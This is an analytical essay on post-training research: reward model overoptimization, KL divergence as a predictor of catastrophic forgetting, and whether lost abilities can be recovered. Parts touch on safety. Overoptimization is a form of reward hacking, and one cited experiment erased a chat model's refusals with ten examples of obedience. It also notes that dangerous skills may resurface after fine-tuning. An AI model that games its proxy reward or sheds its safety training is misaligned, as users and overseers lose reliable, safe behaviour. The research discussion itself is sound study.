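RLHF raises a reward model's score, which only approximates what people want. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this effect depends on distance from the starting model. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, and then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy.

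They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence D(P ‖ P₀). The gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, followed

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

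where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The square root makes sense because KL grows with the square of a small change. Moving two equally likely answers to 51% and 49% costs 0.0002 nats, and moving them to 52% and 48% costs 0.0008, so twice the movement gives four times the divergence.

Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 20 nats and falls back to its starting value by 148 nats. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

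The gold score rises at first because most answers that the proxy prefers are also better by the gold standard. Even then, part of the rise in the proxy score is not real, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects answers that the proxy overrates. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real. The gold score would then keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Its later fall must have another cause, such as a proxy that is systematically wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

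Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted those results about as well, so the evidence that the score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. More preference data also gave better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's team found no explicit law for this effect.

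For a given method, distance predicts quality on the tuned task fairly well, but it doesn't work across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two. A model can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, or change its behaviour a great deal through a small, well-aimed change. In their experiments, a KL penalty gave no benefit over stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved.

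### Predicting forgetting from the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim that KL does predict forgetting across methods. Their law uses the divergence D(P₀ ‖ P), averaged over prompts from the new task, to predict how much a model forgets about other tasks. If they are right, a developer could estimate the damage to a model's translation or coding without testing either.

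They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

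Training less can reduce forgetting, so comparing the methods at one setting would have been unfair. The researchers instead trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes, and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. As the new skill improved, the older scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on maths. In a separate SFT experiment on the chemistry questions, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

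Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts the loss using a problem small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. For the digits, it only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 6. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

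The two SFT versions and reinforcement learning all fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains, for KL and the other predictors.

| Change between starting and tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, D(P₀ ‖ P) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, D(P ‖ P₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
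| Weights, by spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Raw movement of the weights does badly, and there is a good reason for that. Luo and colleagues show that for small movements, the divergence on the old task's prompts is roughly

½ · Σₖ Fₖ · (change in weight k)²

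where Fₖ measures how sensitive the model's outputs on those prompts are to weight k. Two updates of equal length can therefore do very different amounts of damage. The measure scaled by importance is of this kind, yet it also did much worse than KL. Perhaps the weights had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

Shenfeld and colleagues then manipulated the distance. For each digit, they found the correct labelling closest to the starting network's own predictions and used it as SFT data. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also used SFT to train a new network on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, and the two forgot roughly the same amount. In this network, forgetting depended on the final distribution, regardless of which algorithm produced it.

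The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, because the curve's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show whether the scatter comes from noise or a missing cause. Pooling the methods may also make KL look more predictive than it is. If reinforcement learning produces both low KL and little forgetting, and SFT produces more of both, a curve through the two groups will fit reasonably well even if KL predicts little of the difference in forgetting within each group.

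### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 6, and the starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions, each even digit ends at 0.20, and the divergence D(P ‖ P₀) is log(0.20/0.16), or 0.22 nats. SFT that labels every picture of an even digit as 0 also produces a network that is always right, but it moves all the probability to one answer, so the divergence is log(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats.

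Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that give only right answers, the one that keeps the old proportions is the closest to the start. Its distance is

smallest D(P ‖ P₀) = −log P₀(right)

where P₀(right) is the starting model's total probability of a right answer. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest solution it can represent, under conditions that real networks don't generally meet. And the theorem minimises D(P ‖ P₀), while their law of forgetting uses D(P₀ ‖ P). The two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well for the digits, so this may matter little in practice, but the theorem doesn't quite prove what the law needs.

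There was another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT never sees, and perhaps that is what protects older abilities. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2025) held this view. To test it, they trained the language model on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
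|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model in training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers from another source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the model and trains on the right ones. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO, but without a reference model to tie the trained model to its starting point. 1–0 REINFORCE led to about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO led to about as much as SFT. Training on wrong answers therefore wasn't needed to limit forgetting, at least on this task. The SimPO result may not hold for all preference tuning, because DPO does use a reference model, and in CapTrack it changed models less than SFT even though it used a fixed set of answers.

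Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy training in *Retaining by Doing*, using different tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each cell gives, in points, the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on the other tasks, which include maths and safety tests.

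| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

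SFT also gained more on IFEval, so its larger improvement may account for part of its extra forgetting there. That can't explain the Countdown result, where GRPO gained far more than SFT and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval, so the penalty doesn't explain why GRPO preserves other abilities.

The SFT losses are strikingly large. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in a conversation test fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, compared with 42.0% after reinforcement learning. A model that can no longer hold any conversation at all has probably begun to treat every message as a number puzzle. (Whether its earlier abilities survive underneath is a separate question.)

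### One peak or two

These results puzzled Chen and colleagues because the usual theory predicts the opposite. SFT minimises the divergence from the ideal distribution to the model, which heavily penalises a model that misses anything the ideal distribution contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, so a model can score well by producing one kind of good answer and omitting the rest. Researchers call SFT mode-covering and reinforcement learning mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. In theory, a mode-seeking method should lose old peaks more readily than a mode-covering one.

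They simulated this with bell curves on a line. The target had an old peak near −3, representing earlier abilities, and a new peak at 3.5. They started a single-peaked model over the old peak and trained it until its overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.9. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 with the SFT objective and by 0.70 with the reinforcement learning objective, as the usual theory predicts.

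A model that started with two peaks, one near the old target and a spare one at 0.5, behaved differently. The reinforcement learning objective moved the spare peak to the new target and left the old one largely alone, because samples from the old peak were already good. SFT used only examples from the new peak, so it also shifted probability away from the old peak, whose overlap fell by 0.12. A pretrained language model presumably has many peaks, so the second simulation is more realistic. When the researchers placed the new target further from the spare peak, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

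Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out the mathematics of this picture and separate two kinds of forgetting. The model may give less probability to its old behaviour as a whole, or it may keep the probability while the old behaviour itself shifts. Let w be the share of probability on the old peak. If the peaks don't overlap, the loss for SFT on new examples alone is

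log [ 1 / (1 − w) ] + a term for how well the new peak fits

The first part is 1.39 when w is 0.75, 0.29 when w is 0.25, and zero when w is zero. SFT therefore removes the old peak entirely, even if the model has learned it perfectly, because nothing in the data rewards keeping it. For reinforcement learning towards a target that gives the old peak a share w*, the corresponding part is

w · log(w/w*) + (1 − w) · log[ (1 − w)/(1 − w*) ]

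which is zero only at w = w*. The old peak keeps its share. It also hardly shifts, because the pull on it shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the peaks.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour by assumption, while the SFT data leave it out. If a fifth of the SFT examples showed the old behaviour, SFT would keep a fifth of the probability on it. The theory also describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the experiments found little forgetting even without one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves show that TTT-Discover, a method close to on-policy training, can lose the old peak if it is too weakly tied to the starting model.

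More fundamentally, the old and new peaks in these models compete for the same probability, while a chatbot has a separate probability distribution over answers for each prompt, whether it is a history question or a number puzzle. Getting better at puzzles need not take probability from answers about history, and does so only because the same weights produce both. The two-peak picture fits best when a prompt could reasonably get either an old or a new kind of answer, such as a chat message that the model might mistake for a puzzle.

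### How the law fared elsewhere

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues checked the KL law on 18 runs, covering their two smallest models, three tasks and three methods. One method, Self-SFT, samples five answers per prompt from the starting model and trains on the correct ones. The correlation between KL and the average drop was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation.

GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task. But between Self-SFT and ordinary SFT, the method with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six. Among the 12 SFT runs alone, the correlation is about 0.37. One Qwen model diverged by only 3.0 nats after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points elsewhere, while a Llama model diverged by 70.6 nats after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing. Divergences were generally much larger on Countdown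 than on the other tasks, so a linear correlation can understate the relationship. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation over all 18 runs rises to about 0.62.

Self-SFT trains on answers sampled from the starting model, keeping only the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this gives the distribution closest to the starting model. On the digits, SFT on such data caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, but in the language models Self-SFT caused far more. After training on MMLU, the small Llama lost 34.6 points with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. The Self-SFT model had also moved much further from the starting model, by 39.3 nats compared with 4.1, so this particular result doesn't contradict the law. It does show that training on data close to the starting model needn't produce a model that stays close. The model may have learned those particular answers too thoroughly,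 since it had at most five per prompt and went through them twice.

When Chen and colleagues generated new training answers from the current model at the start of each pass, SFT reached about the same accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than GRPO, which extends the digit result to language models.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) also tested this in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained models on documents instead of questions with checkable answers. The documents were 5,000 invented news stories (KUP) and about 3,200 biomedical texts from BioASQ. For each model and set of documents, they correlated the KL per token on the training text with the capability loss on IFEval and hard maths problems.

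| Model | Documents | IFEval | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news stories, higher KL was associated with more forgetting. On the biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative. Padmanabhan and colleagues take this as a challenge to the law, but they acknowledge that each correlation rests on only six runs. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. A measured correlation of +0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.9. The table is therefore weak evidence both for and against the law.

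They also found a predictor of which abilities suffer. When a model learned new documents, it lost skills it had gained in earlier post-training, such as following instructions, maths and programming. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The method inflates these correlations somewhat, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score, so any error in that score raises or lowers both. Still, the pattern can help a developer decide which skills to check first, which a single distance can't do.

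### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Other work casts doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning inherently prevents forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found similar patterns of lost and gained answers in reasoning models trained with SFT and those trained with reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues found that vision-language models that learned five tasks in a row by reinforcement learning still forgot earlier ones.

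Luo and colleagues think that earlier studies understated forgetting. Lai and colleagues, for example, tested a model on datasets that were two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data quite possibly included similar material. A narrow choice of tasks can also make forgetting look milder. So Luo's team chose datasets published between May and October 2025 on which the starting model did badly.

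Their results need not conflict with the theory of on-policy training. The smallest possible divergence for a perfect solution is −log P₀(right), where P₀(right) is the probability that the starting model already gets the answer right. The closest perfect solution is 0.22 nats away if the starting model succeeds 80% of the time and 4.6 nats away if it succeeds 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning can't find a closer one. On-policy training would then protect a model well when the model nearly has the skill already, but less well when the skill is new. The simulation with a distant target is consistent with this. Small losses also have more chances to add up when a model learns five tasks in succession than when it learns one.

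### Correlation, cause and method

KL divergence may correlate with forgetting, it may cause forgetting, and reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than SFT. These claims need separate tests because any of them could be true without the others, but researchers often treat them as one.

Testing the claimed correlation mainly requires more runs. If the true correlation within one method were 0.5, it would take about 29 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Researchers should report the correlation within SFT and within reinforcement learning as well as over both, so that a difference between the methods isn't mistaken for a general relationship between KL and forgetting. They should also compare KL with simpler predictors, such as the number of training steps, because both KL and forgetting tend to grow during training. The best test would be to fit the curve on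 some tasks, publish it, and then see how well it predicts forgetting on new ones. A study could also measure the divergence on the old task's prompts, as Luo and colleagues recommend, in the same runs and see where the two measures disagree.

It is harder to show that distance causes the loss. The same weight updates alter a model's answers to chemistry questions and its translations, and the change in the answers can't by itself damage the translations. Shenfeld and colleagues admit that they don't know why larger shifts on the new task do more damage elsewhere. Their digit experiment is the best causal evidence so far, because it changed the distance while keeping the task the same. The obvious way to do this in language models is to add a KL penalty, but the results are mixed. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added one during training on the news stories, the loss on IFEval shrank from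 14.9 to 10.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen but grew from 17.1 to 20.4 for Llama.

A cleaner experiment would raise the KL divergence through a harmless change in the answers. Researchers could train one model to solve chemistry questions and another to solve them equally well while opening every answer with a fixed, unusual phrase. The phrase would add several nats of KL but change nothing else important. If the second model forgot no more than the first, distance alone would not be the cause of forgetting. KL could still be a useful warning sign, but training a model to keep KL low might not preserve its abilities, much as training on a proxy reward eventually produces high scores with worse answers.

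The evidence for the claim about method is strongest for small models trained on one task, where GRPO is compared with SFT on another model's answers. That comparison changes both the training algorithm and the source of the answers. A fairer comparison would include SFT on fresh samples from the current model, which did nearly as well as GRPO in experiments by Chen and colleagues. It would also match the methods on new-task accuracy, include tasks that the starting model almost always fails, and train on several tasks in a row. Reinforcement learning might then keep its advantage, or any method that trains on the model's own recent answers might do as well.

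## Is the ability lost or only harder to reach?

After SFT on number puzzles, Chen and colleagues' Llama model failed a conversation test completely. The training may have overwritten the weights that let the model hold a conversation, or those weights may still work but the model now treats every message as a puzzle. The test score would be the same either way. The lost answers that Harmon and colleagues counted also don't show whether the ability is gone or only harder to reach.

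A prompt x can suggest more than one task, k. The probability of an answer y is then

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · P(y | x, k)

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model recognizes an algebra question as algebra 95% of the time, solves 80% of the questions it recognizes, and gets all the others wrong. It scores 76%. Fine-tuning could lower the score to about 16% by reducing only the recognition rate, to 20%, or only the solve rate, to 17%. A prompt that makes the task unmistakable would raise the score to 80% in the first case but only to 17% in the second.

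This explanation goes back to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Palit, Draye and colleagues' *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026) credits them with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reaches a similar view from experiments on several models, attributing forgetting mainly to a shift in which task the input activates rather than to overwriting what the model learned for each task.

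### Changing the prompt

The easiest recovery test is to reword the prompt without changing the weights. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models can do old tasks again when the prompt has extra text before or after the instruction, even if that text is unrelated to the task. Unrelated text gives no information about the answer, so the answer must come from the weights. The paper also tests whether the model answers correctly when given correct reasoning. This is weaker evidence that the model kept the ability, because the reasoning for a maths problem usually contains most of the answer.

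If rewording fails, another prompt might still work. A success can also be due to chance if the researcher tries many prompts and reports the best. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 59% on a 100-question test. The researcher should choose the prompt using one set of questions, measure its accuracy on another, and run the same prompt search on the starting model.

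A second test puts a few worked examples in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers it as a diagnosis: a loss that a few examples reverse is an alignment tax, and a loss that many examples can't reverse is forgetting. But examples do several things at once. They identify the task, show the answer format, and may teach the method. They can also help the starting model, so the fair comparison gives both models the same examples:

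share of the loss recovered = 1 − (gap with examples) / (gap without examples)

The InstructGPT scores that Ouyang and colleagues published are enough for this calculation. Each gap is GPT-3's score minus the score after RLHF with no pretraining text mixed in.

| Task | Gap without examples | Gap with examples | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.8 | 3.2 | 16% |
| SQuAD v2 | 20.6 | 17.8 | 14% |
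| DROP | 14.4 | 7.5 | 48% |
| French to English | 14.7 | 13.3 | 10% |

Adding examples to the prompt recovered about half of the loss on DROP and little of the other losses. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the examples recovered the whole DROP loss. Some of the recovery on DROP may have happened only because the examples showed the model how short an answer should be. The remaining gaps may reflect lost ability, or a better prompt might have closed them.

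### Retraining, and why half the data must stay out

Brief retraining on old data can recover abilities that no prompt brings back, but it can also teach them again. Suppose a model no longer gives the birth cities of 1,000 people. If a researcher retrains it on all 1,000 and tests it on the same people, it will do well whether it still had the facts or has just learned them. Retraining on only 500 people doesn't teach the model where the other 500 were born, so if it had lost those facts, it would get about 0.5% of them right by guessing among 200 possible cities.

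*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on a model trained from scratch. The model first learned biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. Fine-tuning then taught it to answer questions, first about people it already knew and then about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of that last stage's 62,500 steps. The researchers then took models saved at various points, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models saved during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model saved at the end. They measured the fall by the first token of each answer and the recovery by the whole answer, which is harder to get right,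 so the change of measure can't have produced the recovery.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the early steps undo what they call task alignment, the link between a type of question and the knowledge that answers it. In those steps, the weights changed along nearly the same directions as when the model learned to answer the old questions. Changes in the bottom layers, which process the text first, seemed to matter most. Freezing some of those layers while the model learned about the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%.

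The held-out half works well for facts because the fictional people's attributes were drawn at random, so learning one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. It works less well for skills, because retraining on half of a set of algebra problems teaches a method that also solves the other half. Testing a skill therefore needs a control, a similar model that never had the skill and gets the same retraining.

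The same paper's safety experiment also needs a control. Training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples of acting as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The refusals may have brought back the earlier safety training, but refusing is a simple behavior, and ten examples repeated ten times might also teach it to a model that never had safety training.

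*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that concepts deliberately erased from small networks can re-emerge after fine-tuning on other concepts. It compares the direction of the recovery training with the direction of the erasure, to see whether the weights reverse their earlier changes or recover the old behaviour through different ones. Anyone who interprets retraining as uncovering old knowledge could run the same check.

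### Old facts that return without retraining

Palit and colleagues found a case where a model recovered old facts without being trained on them again. They trained small language models on fictional biographies of two groups, A and B, with 2,000 people in each. For each attribute, such as city or employer, they split the possible answers into two halves and used one half for group A and the other for group B. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people.

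When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of the facts about A dropped sharply, recovered and then declined again. In a model with the usual transformer components, it fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and then fell to 75%. In a simpler version without feed-forward blocks, it fell as low as 12%. At that low point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts, so the errors occurred mostly because the model ranked answers from B's half above the correct one.

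To explain this, the researchers built a two-layer network that stores facts as pairs. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. All keys have a part in common:

key = √α · (shared part) + √(1 − α) · (the fact's own part)

The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a vector of numbers. A normalisation step rescales that vector to a fixed length, and the second layer turns it into a score for each possible answer.

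The collapse comes from the shared part. Any two keys overlap by about α, so a weight change made for a new fact also moves the hidden states of the old ones:

movement of each old state ≈ −α · (average error on the new facts)

At first the errors on the new facts have much in common, because the new answers all lie in one half and the model doesn't yet favour that half. This shifts every old state in the same direction. A new fact's own error affects its own state with a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α is 0.5 and n is 128, so the common push has 64 times that weight.

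Suppose the right answer to an old question is Boston, with a score of 5, and the best answer in the other half has a score of 3. If the common shift adds 3 points to every answer in that half, its best answer outscores Boston 6 to 5. Boston still scores higher than every other answer in its own half, so the model has kept what distinguishes this fact from its neighbours.

Normalisation then causes the recovery. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of a fact's own part, at right angles to it. After rescaling, the own part keeps a share σ/√(s² + σ²) of the total length. That is 71% when the two are equal and 32% when the shift is three times as long. The more the common shift grows, the less each fact's own part affects the answer. To a good approximation, training makes the shift grow when

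σ · g − s · m

is positive and shrink when it is negative. Here g measures how much the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions, and m measures the same for their own parts.

The shared direction can move predictions into the right half but not to a specific answer within it, so g soon drops to nearly zero. While each new fact's own part points strongly to a wrong answer, m is negative. Shrinking those parts reduces the error, so the shift grows. Once they point to the right answers, m becomes positive and the shift increases the error, so training reverses it. The old states move back too, because the same weights produce them.

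The erosion instead comes from the facts' own parts, which also overlap slightly by chance. Each new fact therefore shifts each old state slightly in its own way. These shifts accumulate, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the network got a fact about A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

### Testing the mechanism

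Removing any of the conditions changed the result in the two-layer network. With less overlap between keys, or with new answers spread over both halves, recall of the old facts declined gradually instead of collapsing. Without normalisation, recall collapsed and never recovered.

Palit and colleagues also cancelled the common shift directly in the language model with feed-forward blocks. At the bottom of the collapse, they subtracted the average change in the old facts' answer scores, and recall rose from 53% to 99%. In the simpler model, varying the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The theory predicts this if the recovery depends on learning the new facts and not on elapsed training.

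Preventing the collapse did not stop the network from forgetting old facts in the long run. When the researchers blocked the common shift throughout training of the two-layer network, recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A developer who sees old scores recover during training therefore can't assume that the risk of forgetting is over.

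The last experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained language model that initially recalled 87% of 422 facts about the world. The researchers fine-tuned the model either on invented people with random attributes or on real products and their manufacturers. They then removed the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update, where they expected the common shift to be. The table gives recall in percent.

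| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, strongest direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, strongest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts. Continued training also restored some of the old facts about invented people, but none about real products, perhaps because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. The edit still restored most of the product facts. A score that declines steadily and never recovers can therefore still reflect mostly a loss of access.

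The edit also removed part of what the model had just learned, so it might only have undone some of the training. To check, the researchers compared edited and unedited models with equal recall of the new facts. When both recalled 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%, so the edit probably did more than undo training.

These results cast doubt on two proposed shortcuts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests measuring perplexity on pretraining text and treats a stable value as a sign that knowledge is only suppressed. In OLMo, fine-tuning raised perplexity on ordinary text even though much of the knowledge was recoverable. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) counts forgetting as real if the average hidden state on the old task has moved beyond a threshold. In the biography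 experiments, the average state had moved furthest at the bottom of the collapse, when most facts were intact, and it moved back while the lasting damage grew. A threshold on that distance could therefore classify recoverable forgetting as real and miss the lasting damage.

### Repairs that use the starting model

The researchers needed OLMo's original weights to find the direction to remove. This makes the edit weaker evidence that the tuned model still contained the facts, because subtracting the entire update would restore even facts that the tuning had erased. The facts that came back after training only on new people are better evidence, because that training didn't add back anything from the original model.

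Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair models in a related way. They split the update of each weight matrix into directions, keep the strong ones and reset the weak ones to their starting values. They tested this on two models, each given SFT on seven different tasks. Of 126 scores on other benchmarks, 30 had fallen by at least 3 points. For each of those they computed

share healed = (repaired score − tuned score) / (starting score − tuned score)

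The average was 80.9%, and the models kept 97.3% of their performance on the tuned tasks. This shows that much of the damage could be separated from the new skill, which is useful to anyone with both sets of weights, but it doesn't show that the damaged models had kept the old abilities.

Abro and Tahir also keep the strong directions that Palit and colleagues remove. Both choices can be right, because one team studied SFT on whole tasks and the other studied new facts, where the strongest direction carries the common shift mainly early in training. Which part of an update causes the damage apparently depends on the training.

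Other headline figures don't directly measure recovery. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small correcting network to a tuned model and reaches 93.4% of the starting models' average score on general benchmarks. If a starting model scored 60 and the tuned one 54, a repaired score of 56 would be 93% of the original but would recover only a third of the loss. The method also learns its corrections from general questions with answers, so it may partly teach the models instead of uncovering abilities they still had.

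### What this says about preference tuning

The best evidence for recoverable forgetting comes from factual recall, largely on synthetic biographies, and none of it comes from preference tuning. Preference tuning could plausibly cause a common shift too, because it pushes answers to many prompts in the same direction, for example towards politeness or greater length. But a skill such as solving equations may not survive a shift as well as a stored fact does. The finding that tuned models mostly change the rank of stylistic tokens suggests that post-training may change only style, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, warns that such evidence doesn't establish this.

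*RoleMRC* (2025), a benchmark for role-playing and instruction following, reports one attempt at recovery after DPO. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B had become slightly worse at following instructions over several turns. Multiplying the activity of selected neurons by 1 − 10⁻⁶ improved its accuracy by 1.6%. In 16-bit arithmetic this factor would round to exactly 1, so the gain might just be the usual variation between runs.

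The distinction also makes little practical difference to a customer who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer, even if the right one is somewhere in the weights. Zheng and colleagues count a model as having knowledge only if it can use that knowledge to answer questions. By that standard, their model had lost most of its old facts until they retrained it.

I think this objection is right about how to report performance but wrong about what to do next. The measured drop hurts users, and developers shouldn't discount it because a laboratory procedure can reverse it. But if a prompt restores the ability, a developer can add that prompt to every request with almost no effort, while an erased skill has to be retrained, which takes more effort and requires old data. The distinction also matters when the developer wanted to remove the ability, because a dangerous skill that is only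 hard to reach may return after someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

### Measuring the recoverable part of an alignment tax

An experiment on preference tuning could also use invented facts. Researchers would continue training two copies of a pretrained model, adding problems in an invented notation and biographies of fictional people to the training data of only one. Both copies would then go through the same SFT and preference tuning. The tests should accept harmless changes of format, since strict matching falsely showed a collapse in Yuan's study.

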